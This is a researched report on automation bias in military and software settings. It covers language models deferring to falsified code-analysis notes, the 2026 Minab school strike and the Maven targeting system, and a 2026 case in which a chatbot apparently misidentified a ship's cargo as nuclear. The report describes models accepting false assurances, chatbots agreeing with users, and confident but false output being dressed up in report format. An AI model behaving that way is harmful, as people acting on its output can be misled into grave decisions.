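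On average, people move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate to an adviser's, although moving halfway would usually be better if the advice is independent and well intentioned. They seem to give algorithms more weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) in which people moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, and a study in which family doctors judging cancer risk moved 54%. These averages suggest that people are not generally averse to algorithms, though individual users may still reject good advice.

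The aircraft-recognition experiment's figures for algorithm aversion probably include people whose answers already matched the advice. It classed 44% of cadets' responses and 45% of the public's as algorithm aversion, far more than it classed as automation bias. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answers to match it, and the number of responses is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. If those rounds were included, a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as averse to the algorithm.

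By a rough calculation, about half of the cadets' 516 responses, or 258, would have come after correct advice. The researchers classed 229 of these as aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected good advice 89% of the time. But if they had first identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, as in practice, only about 59 of the 258 responses would have started out wrong. The cadets switched to the correct answer in about 29 of those, so they rejected good advice about half the time when they needed it. That rate is still high, and probably well above the rate at which they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

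The same paper wrongly presents the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. It claims that the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected its output, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Nor did Captain Rogers consider and reject its altitude reading, because he was relying on his crew's false report that the aircraft was descending.

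Experiments could fairly measure both errors, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, by recording each person's first answer and counting only the cases in which the advice disagreed with it. The pathology study did this for accepted advice and found 29 helpful changes and 38 harmful ones. These counts do not show how often experts rejected good advice, because that also depends on how many times the AI could have corrected them. The researchers thought the experts were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether the AI was right or wrong. If so, experience may protect experts from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice.

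### Language models that rely on a software tool

*Trusting the Tool* tested whether language models defer to a computer aid as people do. The models judged whether functions written in the programming languages C and C++ contained a security flaw. They also received notes from a program that analyses code. The researchers knew the correct answers because they used 916 pairs of functions, with a flawed version and its repaired version in each pair.

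The researchers then falsified some of the notes. A false assurance stated that a flawed function contained the safety check it lacked. A false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked the check that programmers had added. In both cases the models were given the code, which showed whether the check was there. For comparison, the same models judged the functions with true notes about the same operations.

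False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. After a false alarm, the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. They disputed false assurances much less often. In a repeat of the experiment on seven new models, false assurances again moved the verdicts more than false alarms did. Instructions to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help.

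Skitka's students showed the reverse pattern. They followed 65% of the wrong instructions but missed only 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce. However, the two experiments are not closely matched. The students' aid was silent about those events, whereas the false notes stated that the code was safe. The students also had to look away from a moving target to check a gauge, while the models had no competing task.

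The size of the effect varied between models, and each model assessed a function without the rest of the program. The result still matters for programmers who use both tools. If the analysis program wrongly reports that a check is present and the language model then labels the code safe, the programmer may take the label as independent confirmation, when it is only based on the analysis program's mistake.

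## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was attacking the naval base next door, a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which is a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been part of that base, and an American target database still listed it as military.

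The best evidence of what American officers saw before the Minab strike is in a Pentagon report that was still unpublished in mid-October 2026. By contrast, researchers who run experiments on wrong computer advice know exactly what each participant saw.

### What is known, and from whom

Public evidence shows that the building was a working school and that a precision weapon hit it. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images, social media posts and verified videos to show that the strike came at about the same time as the attacks on the base. The school had its own website and appeared in a list of Iranian businesses.

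An unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said a preliminary Pentagon assessment found the United States at fault. Other news organisations confirmed this with their own sources, and Israel denied any role. KTNV reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. His administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

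Nearly everything known about how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and a few other outlets. They agree that the data were out of date, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because several reporters may have spoken to the same people or to people who had read the same draft findings.

Some important facts remain unknown:

- whether anyone carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind this target
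- whether software proposed the site as a target or only processed an existing record
- what a language model wrote about the site, if anything
- whether the officer who approved the target saw a warning that its record was old.

### Counts of the dead

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's general prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, which interviewed parents, teachers and rescue workers, also counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

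Iranian state media reported that the strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites Iranian authorities for a toll of 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls, and 95 injured. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

The number 168 may originally have been the total death toll. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, uses it that way, while other outlets use it for the children alone. The prosecutor's toll is probably the best because it is the most detailed and came after the first reports. Drop Site's matching figures support it, unless they came from the prosecutor too.

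### How a school stayed on a list of military targets

US forces keep information about fixed targets in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

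In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The table combines these reports with satellite images described by CNN and The Washington Post (2026).

| Date | The site | US records |
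|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base in one compound | Listed as a naval facility |
| By 2016 | Fence between them, and a separate school entrance | No change |
| 2019 | Elementary school | Analyst noted the change in an unconnected tool |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people apparently playing in the yard | Old classification still in the database |
| 28 February 2026 | School in session | Central Command used outdated data to set coordinates |

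In the last step, the DIA passed the information to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to two people briefed on the early findings who spoke to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Investigators did not at first fully understand how this had happened, according to Gizmodo's summary of reporting by The New York Times. The old label is also in some doubt, as Newser relays a claim that someone had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot.

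Sources also disagree about the age of the data. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Both reports could be right if somebody attached a 2019 image to an older description. The age matters because the fence was up by 2016, so a 2019 image would have shown a separate school, while one from 2013 would have shown a single compound. If analysts used the 2019 image, newer photographs alone would not have solved the problem, because someone still had to compare the image with an older one and question the label.

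Military lawyers examine the target list before a strike, and they would have removed a site identified as a school. But a lawyer who reads that a building is part of a naval base has no reason to object. The same wrong entry could therefore pass several reviews because the reviewers all depended on one source, which is known as a common-cause failure. Just Security points out that the naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so much of what the reviewers read about the site was true.

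The problem also predated the strike. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that had examined NORAD's computers, reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database system.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that the US company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging items in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

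Senior officials said that the Pentagon used Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That does not establish that Maven picked the school. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list the military had compiled over decades. People had already decided what fixed sites of this kind were, and the military's AI was designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

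A program that starts from such a record can plot the target's coordinates, assign it a priority and match it with a missile without anyone looking at the building again. A plan finished minutes ago may therefore rely on a ten-year-old description of the target. Officers can notice this only if the record's source and age stay attached to it through every step.

Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are a good reason not to let Maven identify targets on its own, but they do little to explain the Minab strike. They measure how well the system recognises objects in images, and no official has claimed that it misidentified the school in an image.

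Suspicion also fell on Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, partly because the strike came days after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir had used Claude to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Accounts of what the model did there differ:

- Albergotti says that it scanned and summarised documents.
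- The New York Times says that it "does not directly create targets" but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- Military Times says that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.
- The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The last claim is doubtful. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets that day, but The Washington Post credited Maven with generating only hundreds of sets of coordinates. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis concluding that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the targets.

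Nobody has published evidence that a language model wrote anything about the Minab site. If a model did summarise the file, it would probably have repeated the old classification, because the analyst's correction was stored elsewhere. A fluent summary or legal justification could then have made the entry look better supported than it was.

### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, according to Hindustan Times. Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means hitting one about every minute and a half, although each target was reviewed earlier. Albergotti's sources say that people normally review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If each review took an hour, 1,000 reviews would take 21 people two days of non-stop work. Newswav's *Old intelligence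 and AI?* says the military reportedly added hundreds of new locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war.

A large target list is also likely to contain some errors, even when the error rate is low. If 99.8% of the entries on a list of 1,000 are correct, two are wrong.

The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting does not address whether a commander may lawfully strike the target, or should. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could also have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether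 they did.

According to CNN, the targeting system warned that some target records were out of date, but three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the same story, explains that a flagged site could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

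Analysts had not managed to update every record in time. They updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order makes sense for tracking missile launchers that may have moved, but it does much less to protect civilians, because the people inside a building can change without the building moving.

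If most old records were still correct, commanders may have learned to dismiss the warnings, much as hospital staff learn to dismiss sepsis alerts. But a warning about old data means only that nobody has checked the data recently, so it can be right even when the target turns out to be military. In Minab nobody had checked, though a recent satellite photograph could have shown whether the target was still military. Time pressure is also a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews of 2003, who thought a missile was about to hit them. The United States and Israel chose when to start this war, and the fence had been there for about ten years.

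### Cuts to the staff who look for civilians

Human Rights Watch (2026) lists checks that US forces had adopted in recent years to protect civilians. The forces used several intelligence sources for each target, had teams to advise on nearby civilians, and confirmed that a target was military before approving a strike.

About 200 people across the Pentagon once worked on reducing civilian harm. Former staff told ProPublica that the administration had cut about 90% of this work. At Central Command, officials cut a team of ten to one person and later restored a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

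Officials who spoke to Bloomberg named these cuts among the problems behind the strike. A specialist who looked for schools and clinics near the naval base could have found the school with an internet search, even without the analyst's note. At an hour per site, ten people could check 1,000 sites in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need nearly six months.

Still, a full team might not have prevented the strike. The old classification had gone uncorrected for years before the cuts, and the team did not maintain the target database. Nobody has reported whether the team would have reviewed this site.

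### Expecting a check that the software did not perform

Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

If both statements are right, the staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence when it was not. Let p be the share of records that are wrong, and d the share of wrong records that the software flags. If it never flags a correct record, then

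P(record wrong | no flag) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 record in 200 is wrong and the staff think the software catches 90% of these errors. They will believe that an unflagged record has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. If the software does not look for such errors, the chance is still 1 in 200. On a list of 1,000 targets, the staff would expect fewer than one undetected mistake, but there would be about five.

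FirstEnergy's operators made a related mistake in 2003, but their alarm software normally reported failed power lines. According to Palantir, Maven was never meant to flag outdated intelligence. A monitor that detects stalled programs would not have helped in Minab, because no program had stalled.

The expectation was understandable. A system that combines many sources on one screen looks as if it should detect disagreements between them, and its users may have had no way to tell which comparisons it made. Officers could still have asked what it checked, and their commanders should have known before using it to plan so many strikes. The belief is dangerous because it gives people a reason to skip their own checks. Skitka's students made more errors when they felt that an aid had taken over responsibility for the instruments.

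Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's on one point. If the staff were waiting for a computer to warn them about old data, and a computer did warn them, they should have reacted. The warnings may have stayed in the target-development system while the records moved into Maven without them, in which case engineers need to keep the warnings attached to the records. Or senior officers, working with different screens, may have overridden the warnings while the staff relied on Maven. Preventing that would require commanders to take the warnings seriously.

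In the second case, people at Central Command made two opposite errors about the same target. The staff made an omission error by relying on the absence of a warning from Maven, and the commanders rejected a correct warning from another system. Telling everyone to rely less on computers would have addressed only the staff's error.

### Human error or reliance on AI

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame those who collect intelligence and maintain target lists. He argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be a cause.

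The history of the database supports much of this. The entry became wrong when the school was separated from the base, and it would have been just as wrong on paper. Albergotti wrote that analysts had failed to recognise the changes or add public information to the database, but the Los Angeles Times later found that one analyst had recognised them. The more serious failure was that the military gave this analyst a tool that could not correct the target list. It is uncertain whether AI would have done better, because a program connected only to the target database would have had the same wrong entry.

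Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has rejected the claim that military staff relied too much on Maven. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* quotes him as saying that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that human error was the likely cause, but that people should wait for the final investigation. Palantir has a commercial interest in this view. The officials who blame reliance on Maven may have an interest too, since that explanation damages commanders less than the claim that they overrode warnings.

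The three explanations are mostly compatible. People could have left the record wrong, Maven could have processed it as designed, and the staff could have assumed that Maven had checked it. Relying on software for a check it does not make is a human error, so Sankar's explanation and Bloomberg's overlap more than his denial suggests. The two conflict only over whether the staff believed Maven had checked the record and acted on that belief. The Pentagon's investigators interviewed the people involved, and their report could settle this.

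The speed of modern targeting also fits all three explanations. Sankar says work that once took 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to 4. If carefully checking a target takes as long as it did before, it becomes the slowest part of the process, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to cut it. An article in Lawfare argues that the Defense Department's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed, whether or not it included AI. This seems right about the cause, but AI tools can make a flawed process more dangerous by letting it produce more targets.

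### Palantir's new checks

After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that should disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Sankar describes them as additional AI that double-checks work "outside the process that we own".

The new tools support Palantir's claim that finding bad intelligence had not been Maven's job, but they also suggest that the company could have built a check for it earlier. Palantir has not published how many errors the tools catch or how often they reject valid targets. They could expose a conflict between sources like the one in Minab only if they can read something that contradicts the database, such as the analyst's 2019 note, a recent photograph or the school's website. Staff may also rely on Maven more now that it does some of the checking they believed it did,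 which would be reasonable only if they know which errors it still misses.

### An unpublished investigation

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. It completed the first two, which determine whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced it because the strike required an inquiry by people outside the agencies involved. This is a fair reason not to leave the judgement to DIA analysts, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data, but Cohen's sources say that both reviews could have gone ahead at once.

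The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned from the interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information to avoid another mistake. The official blamed the later delay on a need to examine failures that went back years.

In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. People familiar with the investigation said it had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said it was still under way. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but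 the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike on the same day killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

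In July, before the mission reported, a White House official told CNN that the US's own investigation was continuing and that "the United States does not target civilians". Trump conceded that month that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. The White House's statement does not answer the mission's charge, because a military that fails to check what it is attacking can attack indiscriminately without intending to hit civilians.

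## A false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered that an analyst had used AI to help produce the report and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Unlike the target record behind the Minab strike, which had once been correct, this claim was apparently false from the start.

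The public record of the incident rests on one CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September 2026 and based on four unnamed sources familiar with the episode. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and neither did US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reported that US Central Command did not immediately respond either. Other outlets repeated the story within days without adding independent confirmation or a denial. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, gathered reactions from analysts.

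### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees US commando forces. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site that summarises CNN's story in detail, describes these steps:

1. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
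3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found the error.

According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, all four sources described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said that military planes were in the air. A single source both called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes these two remarks to different people, which makes them look better supported than they are.

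Officials discovered the error just before the planned operation, when they "dug deeper into the report", according to CNN. Who they were and what made them look are not publicly known. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they halted the operation before any action on the water, and that the ship continued its voyage.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. If the cargo was one of the many industrial goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, a human specialist might have misjudged it too. The mistake would be much harder to excuse if the cargo had no nuclear use, as with furniture.

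The accounts disagree about who combined the open and secret material. *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a Hindustan Times article that stays close to CNN's phrasing, says the chatbot did, using secret intelligence in government holdings. The Indian Express says the analyst gave the chatbot the combined material. If the chatbot found the secret material itself, it must have had access to government databases, so it was probably a government system. The analyst could have pasted the material into any chatbot, but using a public one would also have been a security breach. CNN could not establish which kind it was. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, the kind of chatbot used matters more for secrecy than for accuracy.

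The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. The Maritime Executive says more cautiously that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and the affair damaged relations but led to no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but a war with China would still have required several more decisions.

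### How a chatbot can name the wrong cargo

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next word, or part of a word, based on the text so far. It learns these probabilities from enormous amounts of text, and further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful. Chatbots are frequently right because true statements are often the most probable ones, but nothing in this process checks the finished sentence against what is in the ship's hold.

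In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists "vacuum pumps", which are used in uranium enrichment plants, food packaging and laboratories. If the surrounding text mentions Iran, a war over its nuclear programme and an intercepted message about a sensitive delivery, the model becomes more likely to continue with a sentence about enrichment. It might give that continuation a probability of 50%, one about food packaging 30% and everything else 20%. It then writes one of them, most often the one about enrichment, in the same confident prose it would use at 99%. The user doesn't see these percentages, and they measure how well the words fit the text, not how likely the cargo is to be nuclear.

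Connecting a chatbot to databases makes fabrication less likely, because the model can draw on real documents. But it still has to infer which documents concern the same ship and what they imply. If it combined an intercepted message about one ship with the manifest of another, its conclusion would be false even though both sources were genuine. People use "hallucination" for both fabrication and mistaken inference, and CNN's account is consistent with either.

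The wording of the analyst's question may also have made the error more likely. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases. It also describes Wharton research in which people spent less and less time checking a model's answers, and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. An analyst looking for nuclear shipments during a war over nuclear weapons would have had little reason to find this answer strange. But the question and the reply are both secret, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation.

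The case is therefore weak evidence that chatbots read manifests worse than people do, since officials wrongly accused the Yinhe without using one. CNN's sources made a narrower complaint, and one of them said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Veteran officials said the technology had increased the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly. They also thought younger analysts were more inclined to trust it. They may be right, but in the Ohio State experiment with nurses and students, years of experience did not reliably predict who would recover from an AI's mistakes.

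### What the standard format removed

Anyone reading a chat window can see that a machine wrote the answer and what question prompted it. After the second use of AI, the same claim appeared in a document "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive. Ynetnews reports that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The AI's role was evidently not obvious on the page, because the officials had to dig into the report to discover it.

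Trusting the format used to be reasonable. Someone had to read the material and think about it to write a competent intelligence report, so a well-written report was some evidence that they had. A language model can now produce the same document in seconds from a conclusion that nobody has examined, so a commander can learn very little about the work behind a report from how it looks.

The rewriting may also have changed the content. A model condensing a long answer can drop a "possibly", and a model filling in a template may supply whatever the template calls for, including a confidence level that no person assessed. No public evidence shows that either happened here, but ruling it out would require comparing the report with the original chat.

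If neither the open sources nor the signals intelligence identified the cargo as nuclear, and the chatbot inferred it by combining them, the conclusion rested entirely on that inference. A reader who learns that the conclusion draws on both sources may still think that two independent kinds of evidence agree, as when infrared satellites and radars both detect a missile.

A wrong claim about cargo is also hard to check from a distance. In 1980, NORAD's officers could compare a false display with working satellites and radars, but aerial surveillance cannot show what is inside a freighter's containers. Sending people aboard to look was the dangerous operation the officials had to decide on. Their best check was to trace the claim back to the intelligence behind it, which is much easier when the report preserves its provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from and how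 it was processed.

### What US analytic standards require

US intelligence agencies already have rules meant to preserve this information, called Intelligence Community Directives, which are issued by the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, and separate reported information from their own assumptions. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Directive 206 requires analytic reports to cite their sources and describe anything that affects how much a reader should trust those sources.

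A report on the ship that met these standards might have explained that a chatbot had inferred the nuclear purpose from a manifest and some intercepts, that no source had stated it, and that the goods had ordinary uses. If the report had put the probability of a nuclear purpose at 20%, commanders might have followed the ship or sought an inspection in port, whereas at 95% an armed boarding could have seemed worth the risk.

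It is unclear whether the directives applied to this analyst. They cover the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services. Special Operations Command is not one of the 18, although military intelligence staff commonly train to the same standards. The directives also cover only finished analysis, not raw reports that pass on what a single source provided. CNN's sources described the document only as a standard intelligence report, which could mean either.

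Even where the directives apply, a language model can produce text that only appears to comply with them. The text can include "we assess with moderate confidence" and a list of genuine documents when no one has assessed anything. The rules prevent this kind of error only if a person reads the cited documents and checks that they support the conclusion.

### AI tools for three million people

In January 2026, a few months before the incident, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". A memo announcing it, quoted by Hindustan Times, called for giving all of the department's roughly three million troops and civilian staff direct access to leading American AI models, including for work with secret material. Hegseth promised to remove bureaucratic barriers and encourage experimentation. He also directed the department to become "AI-first", according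 to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

Officials argue that AI helps the military decide faster, and that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. That argument is strong for missile defence, where crews have seconds or minutes to act, but much weaker for a cargo ship. A freighter at a typical 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so analysts would usually have hours to check a claim before the ship could get out of reach.

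The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, was promoted partly for the task that made this report look trustworthy. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the promise that staff could use it to "conduct deep research, format documents", and notes that nobody has established whether the analyst used this tool. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the platform within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. Twenty million prompts would average about 130,000 a day. If 1 answer in 1,000 were seriously wrong, a rate invented for illustration, staff would receive about 130 such answers a day. Most would do no harm, because the user would notice the mistake or the task would be trivial, but the department cannot rely on senior officials to catch the rest.

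US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools, under inconsistent instructions and safety standards. They said no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Directives 203 and 206 do set standards for analysis in general, but they were not written with chatbots in mind. A particular command may also have had its own rule that the analyst broke.

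Another source, quoted in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. People did stop the operation against the ship, but no one examined the evidence until after the analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer and commanders had begun to act on the report.

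One of CNN's sources said the hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence community. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because most intelligence reports get less scrutiny than a plan to board a foreign ship. A false statement that prompts no action could stay on file until another analyst or chatbot uses it as a source.

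## Design measures that catch errors before people act on them

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 after reading a false intelligence report more closely just before the operation began. Designers can place checks earlier: where information enters a system, on the screen, in the way a person reaches a decision, and in the steps between the decision and the action. The evidence for such checks is uneven. Engineers have studied shared failures of redundant equipment since the 1970s, and psychologists have run trials of ways to make people think before accepting advice. But the evidence for separating test data from live data, or for showing how old a record is, comes mainly from accidents in systems that lacked these measures.

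### Two sources that can fail together

Suppose that two warning sources each give a false warning 1 time in 100. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both give one together on 1 occasion in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). But the sources may share 10% of their failures, for example because they run the same software. They then fail together in two ways:

- Shared failures occur on 1 occasion in 1,000 (10% of 1/100), and each one misleads both sources.
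- Each source's separate failures occur on 9 occasions in 1,000, and they coincide on about 81 in a million (9/1,000 × 9/1,000).

The total is 1,081 in a million, or about 1 in 900, so this overlap makes a joint false warning about 11 times as likely. The calculation is called the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of engineering lecture slides. In symbols:

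P(both wrong) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here p is each source's error rate and β is the fraction of its failures that the other source shares. In the table, p is always 1 in 100.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Two sources both wrong | Three sources all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

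When sources share a tenth of their failures, adding a third source provides almost no benefit, but removing most of the shared failures helps a great deal. The model somewhat understates the benefit of a third source because it assumes that every shared failure disables all the sources. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk analysts at nuclear power plants now mostly use more detailed models, which allow for failures that affect only some of the components.

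β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, provides a checklist of 37 questions for estimating it, which gives 1–10% for sensors. An older checklist can give as much as 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the standard's questions are ambiguous and its scores unexplained. Records of real failures are better evidence, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures for this purpose.

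Two screens that draw on one database have a β of 100% for errors in the data. The second screen is useful if the first one breaks, but it will repeat any wrong entry. The reviewers of the Minab target list had the same problem because they all depended on one record. To find out whether two sources are independent, an engineer can trace each one back to its origin and ask what single mistake would make both wrong. That mistake may lie outside the equipment, since Rausand and Lundteigen's list of things that link failures includes shared maintenance staff, procedures and location.

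Shared failures also make a second warning weaker evidence of a real event. If one source has given a false warning, an independent source has a 1% chance of giving one too, but with a β of 10% that chance rises to about 11%. So if both sources nearly always detect real events, a second warning multiplies the odds of a real event by about 100 when the sources are independent, but by only about 9 when β is 10%.

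When a system requires two sources to agree, either one can block a true warning. If each independently misses 5% of real events, the system misses almost 10%. Acting when any two of three independent sources agree produces fewer false warnings and fewer misses than relying on a single source, with false warnings on about 1 occasion in 3,400 and misses in 0.7% of events. But if β, the fraction of failures shared by all the sources, is 10%, false warnings rise to about 1 in 800, because no voting rule can filter out a shared failure. Using different hardware and software for each source reduces β, although some industries avoid this because the extra complexity leads to maintenance mistakes.

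### Keeping test data away from live displays

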